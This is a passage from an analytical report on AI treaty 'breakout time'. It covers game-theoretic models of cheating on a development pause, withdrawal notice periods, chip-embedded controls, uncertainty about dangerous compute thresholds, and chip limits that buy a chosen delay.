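| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, but is still six months behind | Never supportable |
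| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

At half the monitoring cost, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the length of the pause, which Gan assumes is 36 months. After month 31.8, the follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Gan calls the numbers an "illustrative calibration", so these dates are not forecasts. He took three inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time, and the time AI would take to go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. He chose the growth of computing capacity, the cost of monitoring and the payoffs himself, and writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control. The six-month lag is close to a current estimate, cited by Finke, that American models are about seven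 months ahead of Chinese ones.

"Supportable" is also a weaker standard than it sounds. In the model, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for even at half the price.

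Gan counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower overtakes it. But in his calibration, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the full pause, the leader still reaches the final level of ability first, in month 39.6. The window is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

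The result also changes when Gan replaces his milder risks with those in the scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Cooperation can be sustained only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and only until month 10.4.

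The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from the growth of computing capacity during the pause. The AI Futures Project's plan has a five-year pause, long enough for that growth to matter a great deal. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if research capacity stopped growing, which is a good argument for capping chip production. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow such a cap. The JCPOA would have faced the same problem from 2026, when its limits on centrifuges would have begun to expire.

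### Notice periods and exit terms

A government can also withdraw from an agreement openly. Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but only after 12 months' notice. Among earlier treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

Scher and colleagues add a condition for which they find no real precedent. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to give up or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Afterwards, other states could still act against it, including with military force, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

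Removing the hardware provides most of the protection. If a state only had to give notice, it could spend the year preparing, start training the day it left and finish a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips a month later. Without its chips, it would have to build a data centre and find new chips, which treaty members could not sell to it. But a government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. One remedy they mention is for the United States and China to install switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

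Finke arrives at a much shorter notice period of four months because he considers a different danger. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, and that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. If it can finish in four months, members that must give a year's notice would still be bound by the agreement while it caught up. Four months is shorter than most treaty notice periods, falling at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke notes that members might need an even shorter period if construction gets faster, and that his reasoning assumes they have no reliable way to predict or prevent the outsider's build-up.

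A long notice period protects members when one of them leaves, but it slows their response to a state that never joined. A drafter could address both risks by requiring 12 months' notice and the removal of hardware when a state withdraws, and by letting the members jointly raise the limit at short notice if an outsider approaches it. Finke also recommends separating the end of the restrictions from withdrawal. The agreement would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would decide under what conditions AI development could safely resume. None of the treaties he surveyed names conditions that would end the treaty itself.

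Aarne and Petrie propose making it harder to leave an agreement suddenly by building the rules into the chips, once governments have controls they can trust. A chip could block a forbidden training run, and no government could change the rules without the other members' digital signatures. A state that wanted to leave would first have to make new chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react. But one hidden flaw could lift the restrictions on all of a state's chips at once while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

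They also work out how much warning such an agreement needs. If cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning a race W, and losing one nothing, then neither side gains by cheating first as long as:

W × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (first cheater's chance of winning) < 1

They suggest 1.5 for W, the value of winning, and 10 percent for the chance of catastrophe in a race. With these values, a government should cheat only if it expects at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If cheating is detected quickly, going first gives little advantage and the chance of winning stays near 50 percent. But if W is 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, so a fairly small head start would be enough to tempt a government to cheat.

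### The unknown finish

Uranium breakout ends when the state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, and disagreement over that amount changes the breakout time by only a month or two. AI has no agreed endpoint. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states that nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous ability. It calls the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that this much compute is not enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins.

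Proposed caps on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. If training a dangerous model could take any amount of compute in that range, a state with 10,000 H100s would need between three days and eight years to train one. By comparison, reasonable assumptions gave Iran a breakout time of 7.5 to 14 months under the JCPOA.

*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes taking the idea directly from the Iran deal and setting limits on AI so that even a skilled, well-funded team would need a fixed time to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. It suggests a target of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure would be at least one. A stricter limit on chips could compensate for a more capable permitted model, much as fewer centrifuges could compensate for a larger stockpile.

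This is the right way to use breakout time, but a twofold or threefold margin is far too small when the finish is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. That margin would cover only about a year of improvement in methods, even at the threefold rate.

The post also points out that AI models help to build their successors, so the last part of the distance may take less time than the part before it. A stock of enriched uranium shortens breakout because much of the work is already done, but it does not make the centrifuges run faster. Barnett adds that a model able to automate AI research could quickly improve training methods just by running, without another large training run. The formula at the start of this section does not account for that route.

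Existing models may already need little further training to become dangerous. MIRI considers this plausible because AI companies say they can no longer rule out that their models would substantially help a novice with biological or chemical weapons, and because AI is starting to speed up AI research. If an existing model needed only 10^23 FLOP of further training to become dangerous, sixteen H100s could supply it in six months and 10,000 could do it in seven hours. The forum post's writer thinks AI is only one or two years from fully automating its own improvement, which is less than the breakout time the post calls for. The writer therefore suggests destroying the weights of some of the best current models. This would lengthen the breakout time only if nobody had kept a copy, and Barnett doubts that one state could prove that to another.

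A dangerous model can also be stolen by copying it, which has no equivalent for uranium. The thief's breakout time is roughly zero, whatever the limits on training. The owner of 25 kilograms of stolen weapons-grade uranium can discover the theft by weighing what is left, but a stolen model remains in its owner's files, so a count would show nothing missing.

### The delay that a hardware limit can buy

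These are strong objections to any claim that a state is "one year from dangerous AI", but they do not apply to the narrower claim that it is one year from completing a specified training run. Outsiders could measure most of the inputs to that estimate now, if governments gave them access.

| Input | Could outsiders measure it today? |
|---|---|
| Speed of each type of chip | Yes |
| Share of that speed a run actually uses | Yes, with access to the data centre |
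| Chips in declared data centres | Yes, and most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large ones |
| Newly made chips | Yes, since only a few factories make them |
| Time to build a data centre | Roughly, from recent projects |
| Hidden chips | Only large clusters, and not reliably if someone conceals them |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Poorly; estimates run from 1.6 to 60 times |
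| Compute needed for a dangerous model | No |

A drafter can also turn the formula round and ask how many chips would give a chosen delay:

Chips allowed = FLOP in the run / (useful FLOP/s per chip × delay in seconds)

Not counting set-up, about 80 H100s would take one year to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. The same delay requires a limit of about 800 H100s for 10^25 FLOP, 8,000 for 10^26 and 80,000 for 10^27. Halving the number of chips doubles the delay, whichever size of run turns out to be dangerous.

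Outsiders can probably find unconcealed sites of about 10,000 H100s, so searching for undeclared sites could help check a promised one-year breakout time for runs of roughly 10^26 FLOP or more. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, governments would have to rule out clusters of 800 chips, which are too small to find reliably this way.

The delay also needs to be recalculated regularly. If the compute needed for the same result fell threefold each year, then after two years, training that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take about 10^25, and the number of chips that gives a one-year delay would fall from 8,000 to about 900. The parties to an agreement could publish the delay for several sizes of training run and update the figures each year, so that governments could see how much time they were losing even before they agreed on which size was dangerous.
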